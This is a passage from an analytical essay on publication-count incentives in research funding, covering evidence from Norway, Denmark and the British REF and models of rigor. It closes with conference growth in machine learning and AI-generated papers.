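For the number of publications, b was 0.19 and c was −0.012, which means a rise of roughly 19 percent at first, 12 percent after six years and none after about 16. This estimate assumes that world output followed a steady trend, but Scopus, the database Checchi and colleagues used, kept adding journals and may have added many more in some years than in others. When they allowed world output to vary freely from year to year, the initial effect shrank to about 14 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

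Their two measures of quality gave different answers.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers in the top 10% of journals | +0.3 percentage points | −0.9 to +1.5 |
| Citations per paper, as a percentage of the world average | +4.7 percentage points | −0.6 to +10 |

The estimates allow for yearly jumps, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The first row rules out a large move into or out of leading journals. The second suggests a possible gain, but its interval includes zero, and the paper calls the result weakly significant. It is also unclear which type of system would be responsible for any gain. After controls for research spending and staff, the gain came from countries with peer review, but in the breakdown by field it came mostly from countries with formulas, and mainly in agriculture, medicine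 and the social sciences.

The panel data cannot settle the Australian dispute because they begin a year after Australia's formula did. They also list Australia as having introduced peer review in 2002. *Performance-based research funding* (Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and colleagues, 2023) dates the Australian formula to 1995–2009 and panel assessment to 2010, so Australia was already paying for publications in its "before" years. Romania is classed as a country without performance-based funding, although it started paying authors for articles in 2007. Mistakes of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The data also do not separate formulas with weights from formulas without them, so they cannot be used to judge the Norwegian design.

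A second paper, *How to Pay for Scientific Research* (Checchi, De Fraja and colleagues, 2024), covers the same 31 countries and years. It found modest increases in quantity and prestige but no effect on influence, its term for long-term scientific impact. At first this seems to reverse the earlier results, which showed a gain in citations but none in journal standing.

Much of the difference between the studies' results probably comes from their different measures. A researcher who moves from a middling journal to a good one improves a general index of prestige, but she raises the share of papers in the top tenth of journals only if the new journal is in that group. Average citations and long-term influence can also diverge. A better-known journal brings a paper more readers when it appears, and some of them cite it in passing, but colleagues will build on it years later only if it contains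 something they need. The 2019 gain in citations was also barely distinguishable from zero, so finding no effect on a related measure hardly contradicts it.

The 2024 paper did find greater influence in countries where universities have more freedom over hiring and promotion. This fits the evidence from Norway and Denmark that a national formula acts mainly through the consequences managers attach to it. But countries that give universities this freedom may have other advantages, such as the ability to recruit abroad. The two papers are also not independent evidence, because they cover the same countries over the same period and share an author.

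### British universities and American stand-ins

Britain caps submissions, so its system tests performance-based funding in general more than publication counting. Banal-Estañol and colleagues studied the change from the Research Assessment Exercise to the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF) in economics and business only. The REF raised the reward for work that panels rated world-leading and paid nothing for work below the "internationally excellent" grade.

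Every British university went through the change at once, so the comparison group comes from American universities, combined using the synthetic control method. For example, the publications of a British business school might have moved in step with a blend of 60 percent of one American school and 40 percent of another between 2001 and 2008. The blend's output from 2009 to 2014 is then an estimate of what the British school would have published under the old rules.

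British departments published more than the American departments used for comparison, especially from 2012 to 2014, and also published more in top journals, by a smaller margin. But the number of authors at British universities also grew, and neither total publications nor top-journal publications per author changed significantly. The universities seem to have improved their results by recruiting more people who published, rather than by making researchers more productive. Hiring a strong economist from a rival helps a university as much as training one, but it adds nothing to the country's research unless she comes from abroad or would otherwise have left the field.

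The gain in top journals was confined to the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities. Some universities moved their economists from the economics panel to the business panel for the 2014 assessment. The share of their economics papers in top journals fell relative to the comparison group, with no matching improvement in business. All of these results concern journal prestige. They also assume that American universities are a fair comparison for 2009–2014, but the financial crisis may have affected university budgets differently in Britain and the United States.

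Citations to British research as a whole were rising too. *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* reports that Britain's citation impact had overtaken that of the United States, Germany and France, almost entirely because of the natural sciences, especially biology, astronomy and the earth sciences. Business and management, where Banal-Estañol and colleagues found more papers in top journals, contributed very little.

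### Papers before a deadline

A team led by the economist Moqi Groen-Xu compared papers that researchers in Britain published shortly before and after four assessment deadlines, in 1996, 2001, 2008 and 2014. According to Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows*, the study covered 3,597,272 publications. Before each deadline, researchers published significantly more papers, and in lower-impact journals. Other authors cited these papers less and stopped citing them sooner, and journals retracted more of them. After each deadline, the pattern reversed abruptly.

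A reader of Times Higher Education's *In response* described the pressure to publish before the 2014 assessment. Researchers needed four outputs, and about 25 percent of those universities submitted were published in the final year of the assessment period, compared with about 10 percent in the first. Someone with three good papers and a few months left had a strong incentive to finish a fourth quickly.

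Groen-Xu's team checked whether researchers simply have productive and unproductive years, and found that the same people published at a steadier pace in years they spent outside Britain. The assessment therefore appears to cause the cycle. It is harder to tell how much the cycle harms research, because rushing papers and reordering them both produce weaker papers before the deadline and stronger ones after it. One researcher may have a promising study that needs another year and publish it half-finished to make the deadline, which makes the study worse. Another may have a minor paper finished and a major one in progress. He publishes the minor paper before the deadline and the major one after it, as he might have done anyway, and neither paper is worse as a result.

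The higher rate of retractions suggests that some of the haste did damage. Measuring the total would require comparing complete assessment cycles with the same years in a country that has no deadlines. Groen-Xu expected the effect to vary by field. She said that an assessment every five years may make little difference to which projects people choose or where they publish in fast-moving fields such as computer science, but can seriously disrupt work that takes longer than five years. Norway and Denmark counted publications every year, so their researchers had no single large deadline to rush for, but a slow project also went longer without bringing anything in.

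### Denmark since 2010

Danish research had an unusually high citation impact when the country adopted its publication indicator in 2009. It had risen so steeply over the previous two decades that people spoke of a "Danish miracle". Critics at the Technical University of Denmark asked why the country should risk this position by paying for more papers, when its researchers already published internationally and did it well.

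*The scientific impact of Danish research 1980-2020* documents a continuous decline in relative citation impact from 2010 onward, across the major fields and most universities. Denmark has moved from a small group of leading countries into a much larger group that is still above the world average. This appears to confirm the concern that counting publications lowers citation impact.

However, the decline began too close to the indicator's introduction for the indicator to easily explain its onset. The first payments came only in 2010, and most papers from that year report research that began before anyone knew the rules. Any effect of the indicator should have started small and grown over several years, so it could still have contributed to the decline later.

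Several countries with which Denmark often compares itself also declined, though later and less steeply. Part of the decline may come from a rise in the world average against which citation impact is measured. If the average Danish paper in a field has 15 citations and the world average is 10, Denmark scores 1.5. If papers from elsewhere improve until the world average is 12, Denmark drops to 1.25 with the same 15 citations. *The dynamically changing publication universe as a reference point in national impact* (2018) examines this problem for the growth of Chinese publishing. But a change in the world average affects every country, so it doesn't explain why Denmark's fall was steeper.

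Norway used nearly the same weights without a comparable decline, so the weights alone are unlikely to have caused Denmark's. The indicator also did not put highly cited universities at a disadvantage. Schneider compared each university's share of science and technology publications in 2009 with its shares of points and citations. The Technical University gained the most from the points, although it would have gained more from a formula based on citations, as it had argued.

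The critics could still be partly right. Denmark started with higher citation impact than Norway, and a formula that encourages people to publish more might do little harm in a country with average impact but more in one near the top. Testing this would require comparing Denmark with similar high-impact countries that never paid for publications, such as Switzerland, which the 31-country panel lists as having no performance-based funding. A recovery in Danish impact after the indicator ended would also support the critics, but the Danish series stops in 2020, a year before the government froze the indicator.

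## The effect on rigor

The Norwegian and Danish evaluations measured output, venues and citations, but not whether the results were right. To measure that, someone would have to rerun a sample of studies from before and after each reform, and do the same in a country that kept its old rules. Citation figures are a poor substitute because most readers cannot tell which papers are wrong, so citation impact could have stayed flat even if the share of wrong results in Norwegian papers had doubled. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, point out that scholars often cite a result without knowing that others have discredited it.

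The worry that counting papers harms rigor rests on theory and on evidence about related incentives, such as cash bonuses and races to publish first.

### Two careful studies or six quick ones

A hypothetical researcher can spend a year on either two careful studies, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, or six quick ones, each with a 40 percent chance.

| Plan | Papers | Expected right results | Expected wrong results |
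|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Quick | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The quick plan produces twice as many right results as the careful plan and twelve times as many wrong ones. If a right result is worth 1 and a wrong one does k units of harm, the careful plan is worth 1.8 − 0.2k and the quick plan 3.6 − 2.4k. The careful plan is therefore better once k exceeds 1.8/2.2, or about 0.8. A wrong hint about which chemical to test next may lead a colleague to run one failed experiment, so the quick plan could well be better for work like that. If doctors change a treatment because of a wrong result, k could be 10 or more.

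A flat rate per paper pays three times as much for the quick plan as for the careful one, whatever k is. Norway's weights narrow the gap. If level 2 journals accept both careful studies and none of the quick ones, each plan earns 6 points. If they accept each careful study only half the time, the careful plan earns 4 points on average.

Punishing mistakes could also change the choice, but only if people find them. Suppose a researcher loses the credit of f papers for each exposed mistake, and others expose a share q of all mistakes. Under a flat rate, she does better with the careful plan only if f is greater than 4/(2.2q). If others expose one mistake in 20, the penalty must exceed about 36 papers. If they expose one in 100, it must exceed about 180. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1 percent of psychological research is ever replicated.

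### When writing competes with checking

For a count-based reward to make research less rigorous, several things must be true:

- The reward reaches the people who do the research, as it often did in Norway and Denmark.
- Checking takes time that could go into another paper.
- Whoever gives the reward does not know how well the researcher checked the work.
- Mistakes cost the author little afterward.
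- Researchers respond by checking less, or careful researchers lose their jobs to careless ones.

A publication count does not measure how carefully researchers check their work, although journal reviewers catch some careless work before it is published. It is less obvious that checking and writing compete for time, a condition central to a model by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom.

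*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they have a good measure of output, because most jobs include several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, critics of paying teachers according to test scores argue that teachers will spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

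In the model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks. For a researcher, task 1 could be writing papers and task 2 checking them. The employer values both but can measure only task 1, and pays a rate α for each unit of it. The best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more writing and a little more checking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much harder extra writing makes extra checking. The denominator reduces the payment when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r).

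The result depends mainly on C₁₂. In one example, extra checking is worth twice as much as extra writing (B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2), C₂₂ is 1, and the measure has no noise.

| Relation between the tasks | C₁₂ | Best rate of pay for writing |
|---|---|---|
| They compete strongly | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| They compete weakly | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| They are independent | 0 | 1 |
| They help each other | −0.3 | 1.6 |

If writing papers and checking them compete strongly enough, the employer should charge the researcher for each paper, or in practice pay nothing for it. If the two tasks help each other, the employer should pay more than a paper is worth in itself, because the payment also encourages checking. The tasks might help each other in a team that uses the same software for every paper, since each new paper gives the team another chance to find bugs.

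Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result. If the output is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the worker cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them, then the best contract is a fixed wage. Any payment for writing, however small, makes an hour of writing more attractive than an hour of checking, so she stops checking altogether. On a fixed wage, she is willing to divide her time as the employer asks. The proof assumes that people will do some work without an incentive, which seems reasonable for researchers.

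Real researchers would not stop checking their work because of a small payment. Most want to be right and know that a reviewer may notice a careless mistake. The model therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. It also suggests remedies other than measuring rigor. An employer can encourage checking by paying less for papers, or can assign measurable and hard-to-measure tasks to different people.

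### How careless methods can spread without anyone choosing them

Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker responds to what she is paid for. Smaldino and McElreath show that methods can get worse even if no researcher responds to incentives, as long as labs with more publications train more of the next generation and pass on their methods. Their model has 100 labs, and each round works as follows.

1. Each lab starts a new study with probability h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, where e is its effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer studies.
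2. One in ten new hypotheses is true. A lab finds support for a true one with probability W, set at 0.8. It finds support for a false one with probability W/(1 + (1 − W)e), so more effort means fewer false alarms.
3. Journals publish every new result that supports a hypothesis and none that fails to.
4. The simulation picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again and copies the one with the most accumulated credit. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, with an occasional small random change.

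All labs start with an effort of 75. The formulas show how such a lab would compare with one that makes the minimum effort.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per round | 0.625 | 1 |
| Chance of supporting a false hypothesis | 5% | 67% |
| Publishable results per study | 0.125 | 0.68 |
| Papers per round | 0.078 | 0.68 |
| Share of papers that are wrong | 36% | 88% |

A careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one, so the simulation usually copies careless labs. After a million rounds, average effort had fallen to the bottom of the scale and most published findings were false.

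Much of this result comes from the assumption that journals publish false alarms but not negative results. The careless lab's greater speed gives it only 1.6 times as many studies, and the assumption about journals accounts for the rest of its advantage, a factor of 5.4. If journals published every study, careless labs would still have an advantage, but a much smaller one. The model therefore gives less cause for concern in fields where negative results are as easy to publish as positive ones.

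Smaldino and McElreath then made conditions very favorable to replication. Journals published every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new result. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had received for the finding. The share of studies that labs devoted to replication rose from 1 percent to about 8 percent, but effort still collapsed. Requiring half of all studies to be replications only delayed the collapse.

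A simpler simulation, in which labs did not copy each other, helps explain this. With enough replication, careful labs could earn more on average than careless ones, but the labs with the highest totals were careless ones that had avoided exposure by luck. The full model copies the best of ten labs, so it favors these lucky labs. A field that hired a broader range of candidates would presumably put less pressure on labs to reduce effort, which fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's warning against selecting only the top scorers on a flawed measure.

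The model also leaves out any direct reward for good work. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many hiring committees try to judge quality, and that this may offset the pressure to publish more in some fields. Their conclusion applies where publication counts largely decide who gets a job. A ministry's payment to universities would matter only if it changed whom the universities hired.

Some evidence suggests that hiring has become more demanding. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organization, averaged 22 publications in 2013, up from 12.5 in 2005, though some of that increase may come from papers with more authors. To find out whether methods had improved, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. The reviews covered papers in the social and behavioral sciences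 from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 24 percent and showed no trend. This is evidence that bad methods can survive decades of criticism, but it does not show the decline in methods that the model predicts.

### Races to publish first

The most detailed evidence that a publishing incentive affects rigor concerns the pressure to publish first. Scientists get more credit for publishing a discovery first, so a researcher who fears a rival has a reason to stop work early. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies this in structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

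The archive provides quality scores that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper, which is rare. They include how fine a detail the experiment captured and how well the proposed shape fits data that the researcher set aside for testing. Hill and Stein combined three such scores into an index for 20,434 proteins, using the first structure deposited for each. They also used facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other authors would cite each structure. They called this prediction the project's potential.

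Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race than projects at the 10th, from a base of 6 percent. Researchers finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to work on. Adjusting for protein size reduced the difference in quality by only about 10 percent, but size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore used a comparison group, the structural-genomics consortia, whose mission is to map a wide variety of proteins. The consortia published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other researchers. Their high-potential structures were also lower in quality, but the decline was less steep. The difference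 between the two slopes suggests that competition lowered the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations. This estimate is right only if the extra difficulty of important proteins is the same for the consortia as for other researchers.

A more direct comparison found no link. Structures that had actually been in a race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than others, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein attribute this to a noisy measure. They could observe a race only if both teams had nearly finished, but researchers hurry whenever they fear a rival, whether or not one exists.

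Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because by the same measure, teams in observed races finished about five months sooner than others. Perhaps two teams are more likely to solve the same protein at the same time if it is easy, and that ease would also raise the quality of their work and hide the damage from rushing.

Hill and Stein tried to avoid this problem by comparing human proteins with those of other organisms, since human proteins have more medical uses and attract more rivals. The structures of human proteins were about 0.2 standard deviations worse, although the proteins were slightly simpler on average. This supports the competition explanation, provided that human proteins are not harder to solve for some reason other than size.

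They also ran an experiment in which researchers considered hypothetical projects and were randomly told how likely it was that they had a rival. Among 309 structural biologists, those told a rival was very likely expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned fewer checks, but their score on a list of precautions was only 3.4 percent lower. They were 5 to 10 percent lower on repeating key experiments and running additional ones. A larger version with 8,237 researchers found a similar effect in most of the fields it covered, from ecology to social psychology. Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied, and people may not do what they say they would.

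About three-quarters of the quality gap disappeared when Hill and Stein replaced each structure with the best version anyone later deposited. But improving a structure usually requires a new experiment from the beginning, and they estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A structure with a low score is less precise, but not necessarily wrong. It may be good enough for understanding what a protein does but not for designing a drug.

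These results support the claim that hurry reduces rigor, but publication counts create a different kind of hurry. Under the Norwegian formula, the second team to solve a protein earns full points for its university if a journal of the same level accepts its paper. Anyone paid per paper has a reason to start the next project soon, but no special reason to beat a rival. The damage might therefore be smaller but more widespread, because publication counts apply to every paper, not just those on popular topics where teams race.

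### Pressure, cash and misconduct

*Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?* (Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues, 2022) reports that surveys support the common belief that academics are under pressure to publish and that this may increase misconduct. But these surveys rely on volunteers, who usually report both the pressure and their own conduct, and someone who has cut corners has a motive to blame the system.

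Studies of published papers have mostly failed to confirm the belief that pressure to publish makes research less rigorous. One analysis found that authors who published more had a lower risk of retraction, though they were more likely to correct a paper. A correction can mean that an author made a mistake or was honest enough to report one. Other analyses found no sign that productive authors reported exaggerated effects more often.

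Retractions are an imperfect measure because they depend on whether anyone complains and how the journal reacts. Counting duplicated images avoids this problem. Biologists often publish photographs as evidence, and a paper sometimes presents the same photograph as the result of two different experiments. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, examined the images in 20,621 papers by eye. They found problems in 3.8 percent of the papers, and at least half of those had features that suggested deliberate manipulation.

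In *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis*, Fanelli, Costas and colleagues (2018) studied 346 of the problem papers, all published in *PLoS ONE* in 2013 and 2014. They compared each with two papers without such problems that the journal had published at almost the same time. In 83 of the 346, the authors had used an image twice unchanged, probably by mistake. In the other 263, someone had moved, rotated or altered the image, which is harder to do by accident. For these more suspicious papers, the results depended on the type of incentive in the authors' country.

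| Incentive | Countries | Risk of suspicious duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for authors | China, South Korea, Turkey | Higher |
| Career advancement | Germany, Spain, United States | Lower |
| Funding for institutions | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | No higher, or lower |

Norway and Denmark are both in the last group, which is weak evidence against the idea that their point systems encouraged fraud, because they are only two of its seven countries. They also have national, legally enforceable rules against misconduct, as does the United States, and authors in countries with such rules had a lower risk. The rules, or a culture that led to them, might have kept the risk low regardless of the funding system.

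The link with cash is also hard to interpret. The odds of suspicious duplication were three to five times as high for authors in China as for those in the United States, but they were about five times as high for authors in India, which is not in the cash group. Something other than bonuses must explain the Indian figure, and it could explain part of the Chinese one. Fanelli and colleagues warn that the correlation does not show that the bonuses caused the duplications.

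To remove differences between countries, the 2022 study compared each problem paper only with papers whose first authors worked in the same country. It covered 293 problem papers and 586 others. In China and South Korea, authors at low-ranking institutions had a higher risk of producing a problem paper, and early-career researchers' risk rose with the number of papers they published each year. Elsewhere, productivity made no noticeable difference, and highly cited authors had a lower risk.

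This would fit the idea that bonuses tempt people who have little to lose, but a comparison of Chinese universities does not support that explanation. The lowest of three tiers paid an average of $1,661 for an article in *PLoS ONE*, more than four times as much as the top tier. Yet Fanelli and colleagues found that authors in the lower two tiers did not have a significantly higher risk than those in the top one. If the size of the bonus mattered, its effect should have been clearer across these tiers than it was in an international ranking.

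Image manipulation is also an extreme failure of rigor. A researcher who publishes too quickly is more likely to skip a repeat experiment or overlook an error in her data, and neither would produce a duplicated image. Simple duplications are closer to ordinary carelessness, and in the 2018 study they had almost no association with any of the factors tested, though only 83 papers contained them. The higher retraction rate before British assessment deadlines is better evidence that a national funding system can cause hasty mistakes, but Norway and Denmark had no such deadlines.

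## Publication counts in machine learning

Professors and employers in machine learning do much of the counting themselves, and mainly count papers accepted at a few leading conferences. The ICLR program chairs write in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that peer review helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. Researchers can list an acceptance on a CV within months, but it may take years to learn how important the paper is. The chairs don't estimate how much an acceptance is worth, which surely varies between employers.

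The most detailed accounts concern graduate admissions in China. *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes an appeal published in October 2026. In it, more than 100 academics, many of them in computer science and AI, asked colleagues to stop using paper counts as a criterion for admitting graduate students.

The organizer, Han Xiaoguang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had interviewed a student who had just started his third year and had already submitted a paper to ICLR as first author. The student could not clearly explain what problem the paper addressed or what was new about it. A doctoral student had given him the idea, and he had run the experiments, all within two months. He was in a hurry because he had heard that doctoral programs in Hong Kong expected three papers at top-ranked venues.

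A rumored threshold can influence students even if no professor applies it. Xue Tianfan, who also signed the appeal, once aimed for three such papers because people said a leading North American university required them. He later learned that his supervisor had cared more about whether an applicant's research matched the supervisor's own interests.

Many students reacted angrily to the appeal. Some recognized signatories who had rejected them or who published a great deal themselves. One group at a leading university had shortlisted more than 200 applicants for interviews and trial projects, and a professor with that many candidates can hardly read all their papers. As with Norway's fixed funding pool, nobody's chances improve if every applicant adds a paper. But 侯 interviewed only a few people, so the interviews cannot show how much one more paper raises the chance of admission.

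### Growth at the main conferences

The figures below come from ICLR (2026), ICML (2026), NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and, for ICML 2025, Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics*.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
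| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 27% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |

Submissions to ICML doubled in a year, and submissions to ICLR may have tripled since its 2026 conference. According to 侯, ICLR's submission numbers for 2027 passed 60,000 in September, more than in all its previous years combined. Some of those numbers will belong to abstracts with no full paper. ICLR will announce its decisions on December 16.

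The denominators of the acceptance rates in the table include papers that authors withdrew, usually after seeing the reviews. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports 5,042 withdrawals and 13,763 papers that received a decision, of which about 39 percent were accepted.

Publication counting is only one possible reason for the growth. The ICLR chairs point out that much of it began before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research, and that newcomers far outnumber experts. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, from 75,000 different authors. With so many authors, a few people submitting dozens of papers each cannot explain most of the total. At ICLR 2026, fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted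 more than 20 papers.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. A larger experiment in 2021 used 882 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 percent.

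Although the committees agreed on most papers, a second committee would have replaced about half the accepted ones, because each committee accepted so few. If each accepts 23 of 100 papers and they disagree on 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected. Committees that picked 23 papers at random would disagree on about 35, so the reviews did contain real information.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with later citations. They found no correlation among the accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among the rejected papers, most of which they could trace to other venues. They concluded that reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones.

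This kind of uncertainty rewards people who submit more. If each paper has a 25 percent chance, an author with one submission succeeds a quarter of the time. With four submissions, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

The same calculation applies to one paper that its authors send to four conferences in turn, as long as each conference judges it afresh.

The 68 percent figure depends on the four outcomes being independent. If half of all authors have a 50 percent chance of acceptance for each paper and the other half have no chance, the average is still 25 percent, but an author picked at random who submits four papers has only a 47 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Extra submissions help most when acceptance depends more on luck than on differences between authors.

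An author usually has to choose between writing more papers and writing better ones. Suppose a year of work could produce either one careful paper with a 50 percent chance of acceptance or four quick ones. The quick papers give the author a better chance of at least one acceptance if each has a chance above 16 percent, and a higher expected number of acceptances if each has a chance above 12.5 percent. Reviewers would reject all four if they always recognized careless work, but reviewing is noisy, so each has some chance of acceptance. An employer who counts acceptances cannot tell which ones were due to luck.

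The two NeurIPS experiments found about the same inconsistency in review, although submissions had risen from fewer than 2,000 to more than 9,000 between them. Both took place before the recent surge in submissions, however, and growth could still make review noisier, which would strengthen the incentive further. Reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026. ICLR 2027 would need 240,000 if all 60,000 submissions became full papers with four reviews each.

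### Errors in published papers

Researchers were criticizing the rigor of machine learning papers long before the surge. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that authors often failed to identify what had improved their results. For example, a team might credit a new model design when the gain came from more careful tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt suggested causes including rapid growth, too few experienced reviewers and poor incentives, but did not measure how much each contributed.

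The best-known survey of errors concerns leakage, which occurs when a model is trained on information it should not have when it is tested. If scans of the same patient appear in both the training data and the test data, a model can recognize the patient instead of the disease. Its score then exaggerates how well it will do on new patients. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also examined studies predicting civil wars, in which complex models seemed far better than an older statistical method. The advantage largely disappeared after they corrected the errors.

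Most of these researchers were applying machine learning to medicine, politics or other subjects, and many may not have known about leakage. Paying them less for each paper would not have taught them about it. Publication incentives may still have helped the mistakes persist, because leakage makes results look impressive, and impressive results are easier to publish.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to check machine learning papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text.

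| Venue | Mistakes per paper, earlier | Mistakes per paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 |

Human experts examined 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 83 percent. Most were minor. The increase could mean that authors and reviewers have less time for each paper, but longer papers also contain more formulas and tables to get wrong. TMLR, a journal without submission deadlines, had almost as many mistakes in 2025 as NeurIPS, so rushing to meet conference deadlines is unlikely to be the main cause.

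Other faults have more to do with competition for high scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested methods for improving language models' mathematical reasoning and found that many produced much smaller gains than their developers had reported. One popular test has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Changing the random numbers used in a run can easily produce a difference of that size.

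Repeating each run would reveal much of this noise, but it takes more computing time. A team with enough computing time for ten runs can test two methods five times each or ten methods once each. The second plan is more likely to produce a high score by luck. A team competing for first place on a leaderboard has a reason to choose that plan even if nobody counts its papers.

Companies also select their best results for reasons other than publishing more papers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of 27 noisy scores exaggerates a model's quality. Meta wanted a high rank, and limiting the number of papers would not have changed that.

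Thinly sliced papers are more closely connected to publication counts. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues use the term in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* for large numbers of submissions that vary the same theme. Splitting one finding into four papers adds little scientifically but gives the author three more lines on a CV. Haste may also cause careless references. ICLR rejected every 2026 submission in which its chairs confirmed a reference to a nonexistent publication or a grossly wrong citation. Automated checks flagged many submissions but made frequent mistakes, so at least three people examined each flagged submission.

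None of these studies compares researchers whose employers count papers with similar researchers whose employers do not. The argument that counting papers causes a particular fault therefore depends on whether the fault saves time or produces extra papers, and whether another motive would explain it just as well.

### When AI systems write papers

An AI system can reduce the work of writing a paper far more than the work of checking one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measured task has become easier, while the unmeasured task still takes expert time. The ICLR chairs warn of "paper-shaped objects" made by people who cannot understand or verify the main claims.

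Editors have begun testing whether authors understand their own papers. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that editors at TMLR asked authors what problem their paper addressed, what a symbol meant and which part of the text supported a claim in the abstract, and that some could not answer. An honest author should find such questions easy, but asking them about one paper after another takes editors time.

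AI agents can now produce a paper even when the research behind it has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and handled dead ends badly. A post about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, contrasts these results with agents' progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

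Two questions are a small sample, and the original authors may have judged solutions unlike their own too harshly. But an AI can raise a publication count without doing good research. Suppose someone can generate a paper almost for free, with a 5 percent chance of acceptance. Twenty such papers give a 64 percent chance of at least one acceptance, close to the 68 percent chance from four papers with a 25 percent chance each. A committee counting acceptances would learn very little about the author's ability.

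Xue argues that this has already changed what a publication record shows. A few papers, good or bad, used to show that someone had reached a certain level, but people can now publish without understanding their subject well. He thinks professors and company recruiters have noticed. If they stop counting papers, the incentive to publish more should weaken, but students in 侯's article still expect applicants with more papers to get the places.

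AI systems also write reviews, which could add another source of error. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 in which some reviewers had to work without language models and others could use them for limited help. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. In a survey afterward, however, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5 percent of the other group reported a use that the rules did not allow. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment measures the effect of the policy but cannot establish how AI-written reviews differ from human ones.

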